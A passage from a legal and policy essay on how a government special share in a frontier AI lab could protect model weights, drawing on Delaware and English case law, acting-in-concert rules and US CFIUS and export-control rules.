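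### Vetoes that do not depend on size

Some special shares avoid the problem of measurement by specifying which assets the government cares about. Royal Mail needed consent to give up its interest in any asset, however small, that was essential to providing the postal service required by law. It also needed consent to sell its main trade marks, or to grant an exclusive licence that would stop it from using them in certain countries. A lab's weights would meet a test like the first one, since the lab could not serve customers without them. But the government wanted to keep the post running, so the clause covered only assets that the company would no longer have, and similar wording would not stop a lab from transferring a copy of its weights while keeping the original.

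Embraer's golden share comes closer to what a government would want in a share over a lab. It gives the Brazilian government a veto over "technological training of third parties in connection with military programs", with no minimum size. The veto applies even though Embraer keeps the knowledge it shares, as when it teaches a foreign engineer to build a component. If Embraer's directors approve such training, the government-elected director has 30 days to veto it, and silence counts as approval. The list of matters the government can veto does not include asset sales in general, even of a business as large as the commercial-jet division that Embraer agreed in 2018 to put into a venture with Boeing.

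Suppose the lab with $60 billion of net assets agrees to send 20 researchers to a partner for three months, for a fee of $50 million, to teach the partner's staff how to carry out a very large training run. The fee is less than 0.1 percent of the lab's net assets, far below the threshold in Rolls-Royce's rule, but a clause modelled on Embraer's could cover the deal.

The reference to military programmes would be hard to apply, because the same model can write advertising copy and help plan a military operation, and a partner could learn the methods on a civilian product. If the drafter removed the word "military", the clause would cover every workshop where the lab's engineers showed a customer how to use its software. The drafter would have to specify which knowledge needs consent, for example how to train a frontier model or remove its safeguards. It is also doubtful whether sending someone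 a file of weights without instruction would count as training them.

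## How do courts read a veto that does not mention the deal at hand?

If a lab signs a deal that its articles do not mention, a special shareholder who argues that the veto's drafters must have meant to cover it would probably lose. Delaware law governs the articles of OpenAI and Anthropic, and English law governs those of DeepMind's British company. Courts in both places start from the text of the articles and are reluctant to add a protection that the holder could have asked for but didn't.

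Delaware's judges sometimes called this approach "strict construction". Chief Justice Veasey disapproved of the label in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) but kept the rule that special rights attached to shares must be "clearly expressed" and "will not be presumed". The rule comes from disputes over preferred stock, which are shares that carry negotiated rights, such as being paid first if the company closes. A special share in a Delaware company would be a single share of preferred stock or something very like it, so the rule would almost certainly apply.

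### Removing a veto by merger

The usual requirement of consent to amendments may not be enough to protect a veto, because a Delaware company can also replace its certificate of incorporation by merging with another company, even a shell created for the purpose. Mergers and amendments come under different sections of the statute. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, Delaware's courts do not test a step taken under one section against the requirements of another, even if the result is the same.

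Avatex, a company in poor financial health, tried this in April 1998. It created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into Xetava, which would then take the Avatex name. The merger would convert the preferred stock into common stock and eliminate the certificate that protected it. The preferred holders said their stock represented all of the company's value, yet they would receive only about 73 percent of the new common stock.

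The company's certificate required two thirds of one series of preferred holders to consent to any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The lower court decided that these holders had no vote, because the harm would come from the conversion of their shares, not from a change to the certificate. It relied on a 1989 case about Warner Communications' merger with Time, in which the preferred holders' clause covered harmful amendments but did not mention mergers.

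Veasey reversed the decision because of the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". He reasoned that a merger that left the old certificate without legal effect had repealed it. The lower court's reading would also have made the word "consolidation" pointless, since all the old certificates disappear in a consolidation. The words "or otherwise" would not have been enough by themselves. In *Sullivan Money Management v. FLS Holdings* (1992), the court held that a clause covering changes to the certificate "by amendment" "or otherwise" did not apply to a merger.

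Four years after Avatex, a credit-card company called Juniper Financial used a merger in much the same way. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, invested $25 million in Juniper in 2000, and a Canadian bank, CIBC, took control the next year by investing $145 million. Juniper's certificate gave Benchmark and the other early investors a vote before the company could "authorize or issue" new stock ranking ahead of theirs. In 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million. Only CIBC would provide the money, and the bank wanted senior stock in return.

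Juniper first considered amending its certificate but realised the early investors could block the amendment. It decided instead to merge a new subsidiary into itself and rewrite the certificate as part of the merger. The early investors' stake would fall from about 29 percent to 7 percent, and the amount they were entitled to receive first in a liquidation would fall from about $115 million to $15 million.

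In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, Noble (2002) refused to stop the deal. The clause on senior stock did not mention mergers, although the clause next to it did, and its drafters could have followed the guidance in *Avatex*. Noble found that the clause plainly covered a later step, the actual issue of the new shares. But CIBC had a right to waive the vote on that step, and the exceptions to this right were too unclear to help Benchmark.

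Noble gave this preliminary ruling the day before the merger was due to close, and he was also concerned that Juniper might collapse without the money. But Delaware's supreme court later affirmed the ruling, and lawyers took it seriously. An article in Business Law Today describes investors in this position as "Benchmarked".

A Delaware lab could try to remove a special share the same way. Suppose its certificate requires the government's consent to a change of control and to any amendment of the veto. The lab creates an empty company with no veto in its certificate, merges into it, and converts the special share into one dollar in cash. The same people own the lab before and after, so there is no change of control. Under the reasoning in the Warner case, the clause on amendments would not apply either.

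Even the six words from Avatex might not protect the special share from a merger that cashes it out, because the investors in that case accepted that they would have no vote on such a merger. The government would want to keep its veto, and the dollar paid for its share would not replace it. Requiring the government's consent to any merger would be safer, and Veasey mentions this as a broader alternative. Even without that right, the government would get some warning, because the Delaware Code requires the company to send notice of the shareholders' meeting to every stockholder, including those without a vote.

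The government might also have arguments that do not depend on the certificate. Neither judge ruled on whether the directors had breached their duties, and Delaware's courts sometimes block unfair actions by directors even when the statute allows them. They might well block a merger whose only purpose was to abolish the government's veto, but the government would be unwise to count on winning.

### When the company survives the merger

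A merger can also defeat a clause that restricts asset transfers. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*, Parsons (2013) considered an agreement that prohibited the parties from assigning certain rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without each other's consent. One party, BioVeris, owned patents on a technology for medical tests, and another, Meso Scale, claimed rights in the same technology.

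In 2007 the Swiss drug company Roche bought BioVeris for about $600 million, although BioVeris had lost $27.9 million the year before. Roche wanted only the intellectual property. Within months it closed the research plant and gave every employee a leaving date.

Roche bought BioVeris through a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer creates a subsidiary and merges it into the target. The target survives as the buyer's subsidiary. Parsons held that BioVeris had not assigned anything, because it owned the same patents after the merger as before. If Meso Scale had wanted a say over who owned BioVeris, it could have negotiated a change-of-control clause.

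The same court had been more receptive to Meso Scale's argument in 2011. According to Hunton (2013), a law firm's note on the case, the court let the claim go ahead partly because Meso Scale alleged that Roche had "gutted" BioVeris and turned it into a shell, but the allegation did not change the final outcome.

The clause in Meso Scale was part of a contract, not the rights attached to a share, but it resembles a veto over disposals. If a special share required consent only for a transfer of model weights, a buyer could merge a subsidiary into the lab and control the weights without the lab transferring anything. An ownership cap would probably cover that purchase.

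The veto would not cover the purchase of one of the lab's customers. Suppose the special shareholder lets the lab license its weights to a British data-centre company, under a contract that prohibits assignment. A foreign company then buys the data-centre company through a reverse triangular merger. The licence and the files have not moved, but the foreign company now controls a copy of the weights. The special shareholder could prevent this by consenting only if the contract ends the licence and requires the licensee to delete the files when the licensee changes hands.

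The outcome for a lab's licence could depend on which state's law the contract adopts. In a 1991 case involving Oracle, a federal court in California treated a reverse triangular merger as a transfer. Parsons declined to follow that ruling because Delaware law does not normally treat a sale of a company's shares as an assignment of its contracts.

### What English courts will add

English courts can imply a term, which means reading a document as if it contained a provision it does not spell out. One of the best-known cases involved a special share. When Belize prepared to privatise its telephone monopoly, the company issued the government a special share worth one Belize dollar. The articles let the special shareholder appoint two extra directors as long as it also held ordinary shares of a particular class that made up at least 37.5 percent of the company. Only a special shareholder with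 a stake that large could remove those directors.

In 2004 the government sold the special share and most of the ordinary shares to a private company, Belize Telecom, which borrowed to pay for them. Belize Telecom defaulted within a year, and the government took back many of the ordinary shares. Belize Telecom kept the special share, but its holding of ordinary shares had fallen below 37.5 percent. Nobody could then remove the two directors it had appointed, and it argued that they could stay on the board indefinitely.

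In *Attorney General of Belize & Ors v Belize Telecom Ltd* (Hoffmann, 2009), the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that the special shareholder's directors had to leave once its holding fell below 37.5 percent. The company's articles matched the special shareholder's powers to the size of its stake, and it would have been absurd for its appointees to remain for ever after it lost that stake. Hoffmann also warned that when a document does not provide for an event, the usual inference is that "nothing is to happen".

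The decision helps a government less than it might seem to. The implied term reduced the power of the special shareholder, by then a private company, so that an existing arrangement could keep working. The term did not add to the list of decisions that needed consent.

The UK Supreme Court took a stricter approach in *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015), a dispute over a lease of offices in London. According to New Law Journal's *Not just any old rent, M&S rent*, Marks & Spencer paid a quarter's rent in advance in December 2011, then used its right to end the lease in January by paying a further £919,800. It asked for a refund of the rent for the period from then until March. The lease did not provide for a refund, and the court refused to imply a term requiring one.

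A court will imply a term into a contract only if the term is necessary to make the contract work or so obvious that it goes without saying. Fairness alone is not enough. Ross and Kouchikali note in *Supreme Court clarifies law on implied terms* that a term will rarely meet one of these conditions without the other.

Lord Neuberger, who gave the main judgment, said that judges should treat Hoffmann's remarks as "characteristically inspired discussion rather than authoritative guidance" (quoted by the law firm Fieldfisher). *Belize it or not*, a commentary on the case, calls it a retrograde step to separate implying a term from working out what the document means. This separation probably would not affect the result in Belize, where the board could not work as the articles intended unless the two directors left.

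The court was also becoming stricter in interpreting the words a document does contain. Clifford Chance's *Contractual terms will only be implied if necessary* (2015) describes another decision that year, *Arnold v Britton*, in which the court held that commercial common sense will rarely justify departing from the natural meaning of the language.

### Which gaps a judge might fill

A court is most likely to fill a gap in the articles when the veto would otherwise stop working. Suppose a lab's articles require a particular minister's consent, and the government abolishes the post. If no statute transferred the minister's powers, a court would probably read the articles as referring to whoever took over the job. It might read a reference to the lab's auditors the same way if they resigned halfway through a valuation of a disposal that the articles required.

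A judge is much less likely to extend the veto to a new kind of deal. If the articles require consent to "sell" the model weights and the lab licenses a copy instead, the veto still works for sales, so an extra term covering licences is not necessary. Such a term is not obvious either, because reasonable investors might have refused to give the state a veto over licences, which could provide a large part of the lab's income.

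The special shareholder would do better to argue about the meaning of a word already in the articles. If the articles use "transfer" instead of "sell", the court has to decide what a transfer is, and it can consider the purpose of the articles. Even then, as Hoffmann pointed out, the word normally has to be capable of the meaning the government wants.

A statement of purpose in the articles, such as the "cardinal principle" of British control at Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, might persuade a judge to choose the wider of two possible meanings of a veto. It probably could not override a precise number like the 15 percent limit at those companies.

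A private letter between the special shareholder and the lab's founders would be much less useful. Articles are public documents, so English courts interpret them using only the background that any reader could be expected to know. Hoffmann gives the example of a company that managed a block of flats with tennis courts and a swimming pool. A court refused to make the flat owners pay for the upkeep, because the obligation depended on facts about the property's purchase that an ordinary reader of the articles would not know.

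### The case for a literal reading

These rules can reward a company for finding a way around a promise, as Juniper did. But they also protect people who relied on the articles when they bought shares, often long after the original negotiations. An investor might have found no veto over licences in a lab's articles and paid a price that assumed the lab could license its models freely. If a judge later added such a veto, those shares could lose much of their value. Hoffmann observed that special shares sometimes discourage private investors, and a veto with uncertain limits would presumably discourage more of them.

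The argument is particularly strong against a government. Noble counted it against Benchmark that its negotiator knew investors sometimes obtain a vote on mergers. A government has ample legal advice and often writes the special share itself. If the share proves too narrow, it can also pass a law, which other shareholders cannot do. When Delaware's courts cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity, they sometimes read it against whoever drafted the document, to protect what a reasonable investor would have expected. Unclear wording could therefore count against a state that drafted its own share.

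The argument is less convincing when the party that benefits from the gap also negotiated the clause. CIBC had discussed the early investors' protections with them at length only a year before the merger, so it was hardly an outsider relying on a public document. Tax courts sometimes disregard steps that serve only to avoid a rule. Delaware's doctrine of independent legal significance weighs against doing so, and a government that wants protection from such steps would have to write it into the articles.

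## When do several small investors count as one?

Suppose a lab's articles stop any foreign investor from holding more than 15 percent of the votes, and three foreign investors buy 9 percent each. Each is well under the cap, but together they have 27 percent. In a British company that is enough to block a change to the articles, which needs 75 percent of the votes cast. If the special shareholder found a gap in its veto and asked the shareholders to close it by amending the articles, the three could block the amendment. If the owners of 40 percent of the shares did not vote, the three would have 45 percent of the votes cast.

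A cap on individual holders needs a rule on acting in concert, which determines when the company adds together the stakes of investors who cooperate. Cooperation is hard to prove because investors who secretly agree to vote together are unlikely to write it down, and investors may vote the same way without any agreement because they want the same thing.

### What kind of cooperation counts

The best-known definition of "acting in concert" is in the UK Takeover Code, the rulebook for bids for British public companies. It covers people who cooperate, under a formal or informal "agreement or understanding", to obtain or consolidate control of a company or to frustrate a bid for it. The Code sets control at 30 percent of the votes. As Wedlake Bell explains, anyone who reaches that level, alone or with others acting in concert, must offer to buy all the remaining shares for cash.

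A drafter could combine this definition with a 15 percent cap. However, because the definition focuses on control, it would probably not cover three investors who cooperate to get early access to a lab's models but don't want to run the lab.

Article 33(G) of BAE Systems' articles applies whether or not the investors aim to control the company. An agreed right to influence someone else's shares counts as an interest in them. If three foreign investors with 9 percent each agree to vote together, each therefore has an interest in all 27 percent and is over the 15 percent limit. The directors must then order them to sell enough shares to comply, in this case shares with 12 percent of the votes, normally within 21 days. Those shares carry no votes in the meantime.

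BAE adds investors' stakes together under an informal understanding only if the understanding is mutual. It does this when each investor supports the other's candidates because it expects the same in return, but not when one habitually copies the other's votes, since neither then expects anything of the other.

Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act, which makes investors disclose holdings above 5 percent of a public company, uses a "group" test. When two or more people act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of shares, the law treats them as one person. Four investors acting together with 2 percent each would have to report as a group with 8 percent, but they would not have to sell anything. In an official example given in an article on Mondaq, shareholders form a group when they jointly hire an adviser to help them influence a management decision.

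Whether investors need an agreement to count as a group is in dispute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave guidance on this in *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation is a research body with many members in finance. According to its letter *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026), the SEC said that a group "does not depend solely on the presence of an express agreement". Similar behaviour is not conclusive by itself, and there must still be some sign of concerted action. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) describes a broader proposal, which the SEC dropped, to treat someone as a group member for buying shares after a tip that another investor was about to disclose a stake.

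### Who has to prove it

The Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, presumes that certain people are acting in concert unless they show otherwise. Its *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022) explains that without presumptions, the Panel would have to establish from the evidence whether the buyer in each share purchase was cooperating with anyone else, which would be "unworkable in practice".

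The Takeover Panel's list has ten categories, including close relatives, and a company and its directors. The two on ownership are the most useful for a special share. The Panel presumes that a company is acting in concert with any company in which it holds 30 percent of the votes or of the equity. Non-voting equity counts because a large investor and the company it invests in each have a reason to help the other.

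Suppose one backer owns 35 percent of each of the three investors. The Panel would presume that all of them were acting in concert, and a lab using its test would count their stakes as a single holding of 27 percent. If the backer owned only 25 percent of each, the presumption would not apply, though it would have before February 2023, when the Panel raised the threshold from 20 percent to 30. One respondent to the consultation suggested a threshold of 25 percent, because a holder of that size can block a special resolution. The Panel answered that the Code does not generally recognise this kind of "negative control". A special shareholder has more reason than the Panel to care about negative control, because a blocking stake can prevent a defective veto from being repaired.

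Investors cannot rebut the presumption just by saying that they have not cooperated and will not. The Panel is more likely to accept a rebuttal if the facts make cooperation unlikely, for example if someone else holds most of the votes in the company that links two investors.

Embraer's bylaws rely mainly on relationships that the company can check. Section 12 treats shareholders as a group if they have a voting agreement, if one controls another, if the same person controls them all, or if they are funds whose common manager decides how they invest and vote. Shareholders that send the same representative to a meeting also form a group for that meeting if the representative acts for a common interest. The bylaws presume a common interest if one shareholder owns at least 10 percent of another, or if a single investor owns at least 10 percent of each.

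At Embraer, a group of shareholders shares one 5 percent voting limit. Three investors could together cast up to 15 percent if counted separately, but only 5 percent as a group, before any reduction under the limit on total foreign votes. One foreign member makes the whole group foreign, so a Brazilian investor has a good reason not to sign a voting agreement with a foreign one.

The four tests give different answers about the same three investors:

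| What links the three investors | Takeover Code | Section 13(d) | BAE Systems | Embraer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signed agreement to vote together to gain control | One group | One group | One group | One group |
| A mutual, informal understanding about votes, with no aim of control | Separate | Probably one group | One group | Probably separate |
| One company owns 12 percent of each, and they send the same representative to a meeting | Separate without more evidence | Separate without more evidence | Separate without more evidence | One group for that meeting |
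| The same commercial interests, but no agreement | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |

If a rule requires proof that investors are acting together, doubt works against the government, because investors who hide their agreement well keep their votes. If the rule presumes that they are, innocent investors may have to sell, and the lab may lose their money. BAE's articles favour investors at first, then the government. The directors may assume that nobody is over the limit unless a director has reason to believe otherwise. But if they make enquiries and still cannot tell whether an investor has an interest in another's shares, the doubt counts against the investor. The directors do not have to give reasons, and nobody can challenge their decision.

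For a lab, it is probably better to presume that investors with a clear tie are acting together, since they hold most of the evidence about their own dealings. Money can also largely repair the damage from a mistaken order to sell, whereas a lab cannot reliably recover a copy of its model weights. BAE's version is weak because it relies on the directors to start asking.

### Ties between investors in AI labs

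Singapore's two state investment companies, GIC and Temasek, both took part in Anthropic's funding round of February 2026. The Takeover Panel generally presumes that companies owned by one government are acting in concert with it and with each other. It can exempt a fund that is legally independent and has its own mandate, with managers and operations separate from the government's. GIC and Temasek have separate boards and managers, so they might well qualify. Embraer's rule on common control has no such exemption.

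The exception makes sense for takeovers, where the Panel wants to know whether two funds are pursuing the same bid. A special shareholder also has to consider what a government might tell its funds to do in a few years, and the funds' independence today is weaker evidence about that. A lab's articles could treat funds owned by the same state as one holder and let the special shareholder approve exceptions.

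Many people invest in labs through a vehicle that holds shares in a single company. Suppose such a vehicle owns 12 percent of a lab, and a foreign investor that supplied 40 percent of the vehicle's money also owns 9 percent of the lab directly. The Panel would treat the 40 percent like a stake in a company and presume that the investor and the vehicle were acting in concert, so they would count as holding 21 percent. If the investor had supplied only 25 percent, the Panel would not presume this, and the two stakes would count separately.

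Respondents told the Panel that investors in such funds are passive and normally have no influence over them. The Panel kept the rule because these investors still gain when the fund does well. A similar presumption would help with the limited partnerships that the British definitions of a foreign company tend not to cover, but the lab would need to know who the investors are. DLA Piper's *SEC Staff issues guidance on activist hedge fund Schedule 13D disclosures* (2026) reports that, under guidance issued in July, an activist vehicle aimed at one public company may have to name each of its investors. A private lab would have to require this disclosure itself.

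Some investors are also the lab's suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. A foreign chipmaker and a foreign cloud company could make a similar deal, and each would profit when the lab bought more from the other. BAE's articles would count their stakes separately unless they also agreed on how to use their shares. The American test might combine the stakes if the two companies had coordinated the purchase of the shares.

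Other investors own parts of several rival labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, had invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic by early 2026. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, as well as its interest in Anthropic. Rules on acting in concert mostly don't cover this, because they apply to investors cooperating over the shares of one company. These rules would matter if OpenAI and Microsoft both bought shares in a third lab. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI would not link the two companies under the Panel's current threshold, although it would have under the old one. The larger worry is that an investor in rival labs might use one lab's secrets to help another, which depends more on its rights to information than on its votes.

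### Interests that merely coincide

None of these tests covers investors who share a goal but have no agreement to act together. The chipmaker and the cloud company might both vote for any director who favoured building more data centres, without ever discussing it. The effect on the lab would be much the same as if they had agreed to do so.

Counting them as one for that reason alone would still be a mistake. Nearly all shareholders want the lab to become more valuable, so the directors would need a way to decide which common interests were suspicious, and they could use it against investors who opposed them. A commercial link is more useful as evidence of an agreement. If the cloud company offered the chipmaker a large order in return for supporting its board candidate, the two would have a mutual understanding about votes, and BAE's definition would cover it.

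A government worried about foreign investors with the same interests could instead limit the total share of votes held by all foreigners. A 25 percent limit would stop the three investors from reaching 27 percent, whether or not they had agreed on anything. A private lab would find this limit easier to manage than BAE did, because its shares do not trade on an exchange and it can usually refuse to register a new holder. The limit would still exclude some harmless investors.

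### Ordinary funding rounds

The strictest definitions could make a normal funding round impossible. In American venture deals, the main investors usually sign a voting agreement that settles who fills the board seats and requires them all to support a sale of the company if a specified majority approves it. Read literally, BAE's wording would give each signatory an interest in all the others' shares. A foreign investor with 1 percent of the lab would exceed the 15 percent limit if the other signatories together held more than 14 percent. Under Embraer's rules, all the signatories would form one group, and a single foreign member would make it a foreign group.

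The Takeover Code has a similar problem with companies that go public. The Takeover Panel presumes that shareholders in a private company are acting in concert if they still hold shares when it becomes a public company subject to the Code. If a lab listed in London, the Panel would treat its founders and all its early investors as one group unless they rebutted the presumption.

Broad tests may also discourage investors from talking to one another. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that the SEC's guidance has done this. Its example is a mutual fund and an activist fund that discuss a company's prospects and then separately decide to buy shares. Neither can be sure that the SEC won't treat them as a group, so large investors now tend to listen to activists without giving their own views. The Committee wants the SEC to treat investors as a group only if they have an agreement.

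Much of the Committee's support for this effect comes from comment letters written in 2022, before the guidance existed, so it is better evidence of what investors feared than of what happened. But an American investor who misjudges the rule mainly has to file a more demanding disclosure form, while a foreign investor in a lab with BAE's articles might have to sell its shares, so the same uncertainty would probably deter more investors there.

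The usual remedy is a safe harbour, an exemption for conduct that the drafter considers harmless. The SEC declined to write express safe harbours for conversations among institutional investors, but its staff have since given narrower assurances. Mayer Brown's *No-Action Letter on “Group” Reporting under Section 13(d) and 13(g)* (2026) describes a letter in which the staff accepted that a bank does not form a group with clients merely by signing ordinary derivative contracts with them. Freedman, Mantel and Astore's *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage* (2026) describes guidance that the staff published in September on how investors who report on the shorter form for passive holders may talk to companies and other shareholders. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement*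 (2026), the guidance concerns these investors' certification that they do not hold the shares to change or influence control.

The British rules exempt some investors because those investors do not make the decisions. When a client gives an independent fund manager complete discretion over buying, selling and voting, the Takeover Code counts the shares against the manager rather than the client. BAE's articles disregard the interests of trustees of certain British pension schemes and charities, unless most of the trustees are foreign.

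A lab would also need an exemption for standstill agreements, in which an investor promises the company not to buy more shares. A government would normally welcome such a promise because it keeps the investor under the cap, but it could count as cooperation under a broad definition. Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Takeover Panel proposed in July 2026 to clarify its note on these agreements. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the wider package of proposals as largely codifying existing practice.

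The most important safe harbour for a lab would cover the standard documents of a funding round. It should not cover every document that investors call standard, because a voting agreement can give a few of them real power over the board. The lab could send the agreement to the special shareholder before the round closes, and the safe harbour could cover only the terms disclosed. If three investors later made a separate voting agreement, the company would still add their stakes together.

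## Which rights can give a minority investor access without control?

A foreign investor with 4 percent of a lab's votes may learn how the lab trains its models and protects the weights if it can send an observer to board meetings. An ownership cap does not cover this access, because it comes from a contract with the lab. The investor's stake is also far below any likely cap, and rules on acting in concert do not affect it if it acts alone.

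American law had a similar gap until 2018. A Treasury notice on GovInfo explains that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers, could examine a deal only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) lets the committee review some investments that bring no control. The act's test depends on the investor's rights and has no minimum shareholding.

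### How the US rules define control

Even the control test covers some small stakes. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses it. That power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements to act in concert or "a special share". Important matters include selling the company's main assets, ending significant contracts and setting the rules on its secret technical information.

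Some vetoes, such as the power to stop a sale of substantially all the assets, are on an exempt list and do not count as control by themselves. The committee considers any other veto case by case. If a foreign government held a special share in an American lab with a veto over smaller asset sales, the committee might well decide that the government controlled the lab.

The regulation gives examples of foreign investors in an American company:

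| Stake | Rights that come with it | Control under the US rules? | Over a 15 percent cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate significant contracts | Yes | No |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes | No |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and only the exempt vetoes | No | No |
| 20% | Two of the exempt vetoes and an irrevocable promise to stay passive | No | Yes |

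A 15 percent cap would allow both of the investors that have control and stop one that doesn't.

### What makes an investment "covered"

A non-controlling foreign stake that the committee can review is called a covered investment. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, it must give the investor at least one of these:

- Access to "material nonpublic technical information" that the business holds.
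- A seat or an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone to a seat.
- Involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data.

The business must also work with critical technologies, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data. The regulations call such a business a "TID U.S. business", for technology, infrastructure and data. If a foreign company buys a few shares in a maker of critical technology and gains the right to nominate one director, it has made a covered investment.

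Convertible instruments can also count as investments, so the committee could review a convertible note that came with an observer's seat. The same note would probably not count towards BAE's cap. The American rules exempt certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from the access test but not from the control test.

The committee can clear a covered investment, attach conditions to it or refer it to the president. Most investors can choose whether to notify the committee, but it can open a review even if they don't. Notification is compulsory mainly for some deals involving critical technologies and for some large stakes backed by foreign governments.

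### Whether a frontier lab qualifies

The eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* mostly covers items that other regulations already control, including those on the Commerce Department's export-control list for reasons such as national security or regional stability. A technology can be very important to the country and still fall outside the definition.

Model weights were on the US Commerce Department's export control list for less than two years. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule exempted models whose weights were widely available, and closed models less powerful than the most powerful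 of those widely available models.

In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes. But the entry for weights, 4E091, stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So for about 18 months, the most advanced weights were probably still formally a critical technology because of a control the government had said it would not enforce.

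Emerging technologies under a separate set of Commerce Department controls also count as critical. BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, a page from the department's export-control bureau, lists 47 of these controls, including one that has expired, and none covers model weights. The page also reproduces an August 2026 list of technologies important to national security, which includes "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". That list does not impose export controls, so being on it does not make a technology critical for CFIUS.

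The government can impose and lift controls on particular models even faster. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议美政府持股引发关注 Anthropic被曝尚未进行类似讨论* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story, says that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models because it feared misuse, then lifted them within weeks. If the department imposed the controls by a letter to the company, the controls may never have made the models a critical technology.

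A lab may also qualify as a TID business through its chips or its data. Advanced AI chips are subject to export controls for regional stability, so a lab that designs its own, as OpenAI has been doing with Broadcom, probably develops critical technology. The definition of sensitive personal data includes health information that a business holds on more than a million identifiable people. A lab with a popular chatbot very likely exceeds that threshold, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses. Most frontier labs are therefore probably TID businesses today.

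However, a lab that qualifies only because of its data gets much weaker protection. *Material nonpublic technical information* (2018), a definition in the Code of Federal Regulations for a pilot programme, covered only information necessary to develop or make critical technologies. The current definition also covers information about critical infrastructure. A foreign investor could therefore receive monthly briefings on how such a lab trains its models without making a covered investment. Giving the investor a board observer would make the investment reviewable, even if the observer learned less. A special share that borrowed the American wording would have the same gap.

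### Rights that an investor gains later

CFIUS can review a change in an existing investor's rights if the change could produce control or a covered investment, even if the investor buys no more shares. FindLaw gives the example of a foreign company that owns 10 percent of a TID business and has no special rights. If the business later enlarges its board and lets the investor appoint a director, CFIUS can review the change. It can also review structures designed to evade the rules.

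A special share would need a similar rule, because labs raise money often and an investor can ask for new rights each time. An ownership cap would not apply to these requests if the investor's percentage stayed the same.

### Investors in funds

Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner can sit on a fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment, provided that:

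- A general partner who is not foreign manages the fund exclusively.
- Neither the committee nor the foreign partner controls the fund's investment decisions, or the general partner's decisions about companies in which the fund invests.
- The foreign partner cannot control the fund in other ways, such as by dismissing the general partner on its own.
- The foreign partner does not get material non-public technical information through the committee, or any of the rights that make an investment covered.

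The CFIUS exception for investment funds does not limit how much of the fund's money a foreign partner supplies. A foreign state that supplied 40 percent could still qualify, even though the Takeover Panel would count it together with the fund because of that share. For this exception, CFIUS considers only what the foreign partner can learn or decide.

The exception works less well if the general partner talks freely to its largest client, whose money it will want for its next fund. A lab could reduce this risk by making each fund promise not to pass technical information to its investors, but it would have trouble detecting private conversations.

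### Changes to US investment screening since 2025

The main changes affect how quickly CFIUS reviews investors and which investors it worries about. President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for closer scrutiny of investment from China. It also encouraged investors from allied and partner countries that avoid partnering with American adversaries, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

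The Treasury began a pilot of the Known Investor Program in May 2025 and asked for public comments in February 2026. Investors in the programme give CFIUS information about themselves before they notify it of a deal. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that the proposed criteria focus on an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries. They do not formally limit the programme to particular countries. CFIUS states that the programme will not change which transactions it can review, so a trusted investor with an observer's seat might get a faster answer but would still be subject to review.

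Congress also expanded the separate rules on American investment abroad in December 2025. These rules do not cover foreign investment in an American lab, but they could matter if the lab invested in a Chinese one. On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed regulations that would apply to investments above $50,000 in technologies including AI, but would exclude many stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). Comments are due by 7 December (Treasury Department, 2026, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*).

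### How competition authorities judged stakes in AI labs

Competition authorities also examine minority stakes, because a large company might use one to weaken a possible rival. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which is less than control. The CMA generally finds material influence above 25 percent of the votes, which is enough to block a special resolution, and it may examine stakes from 15 percent. Below 15 percent, an investor normally needs some other source of influence, such as board seats or a commercial relationship the company depends on.

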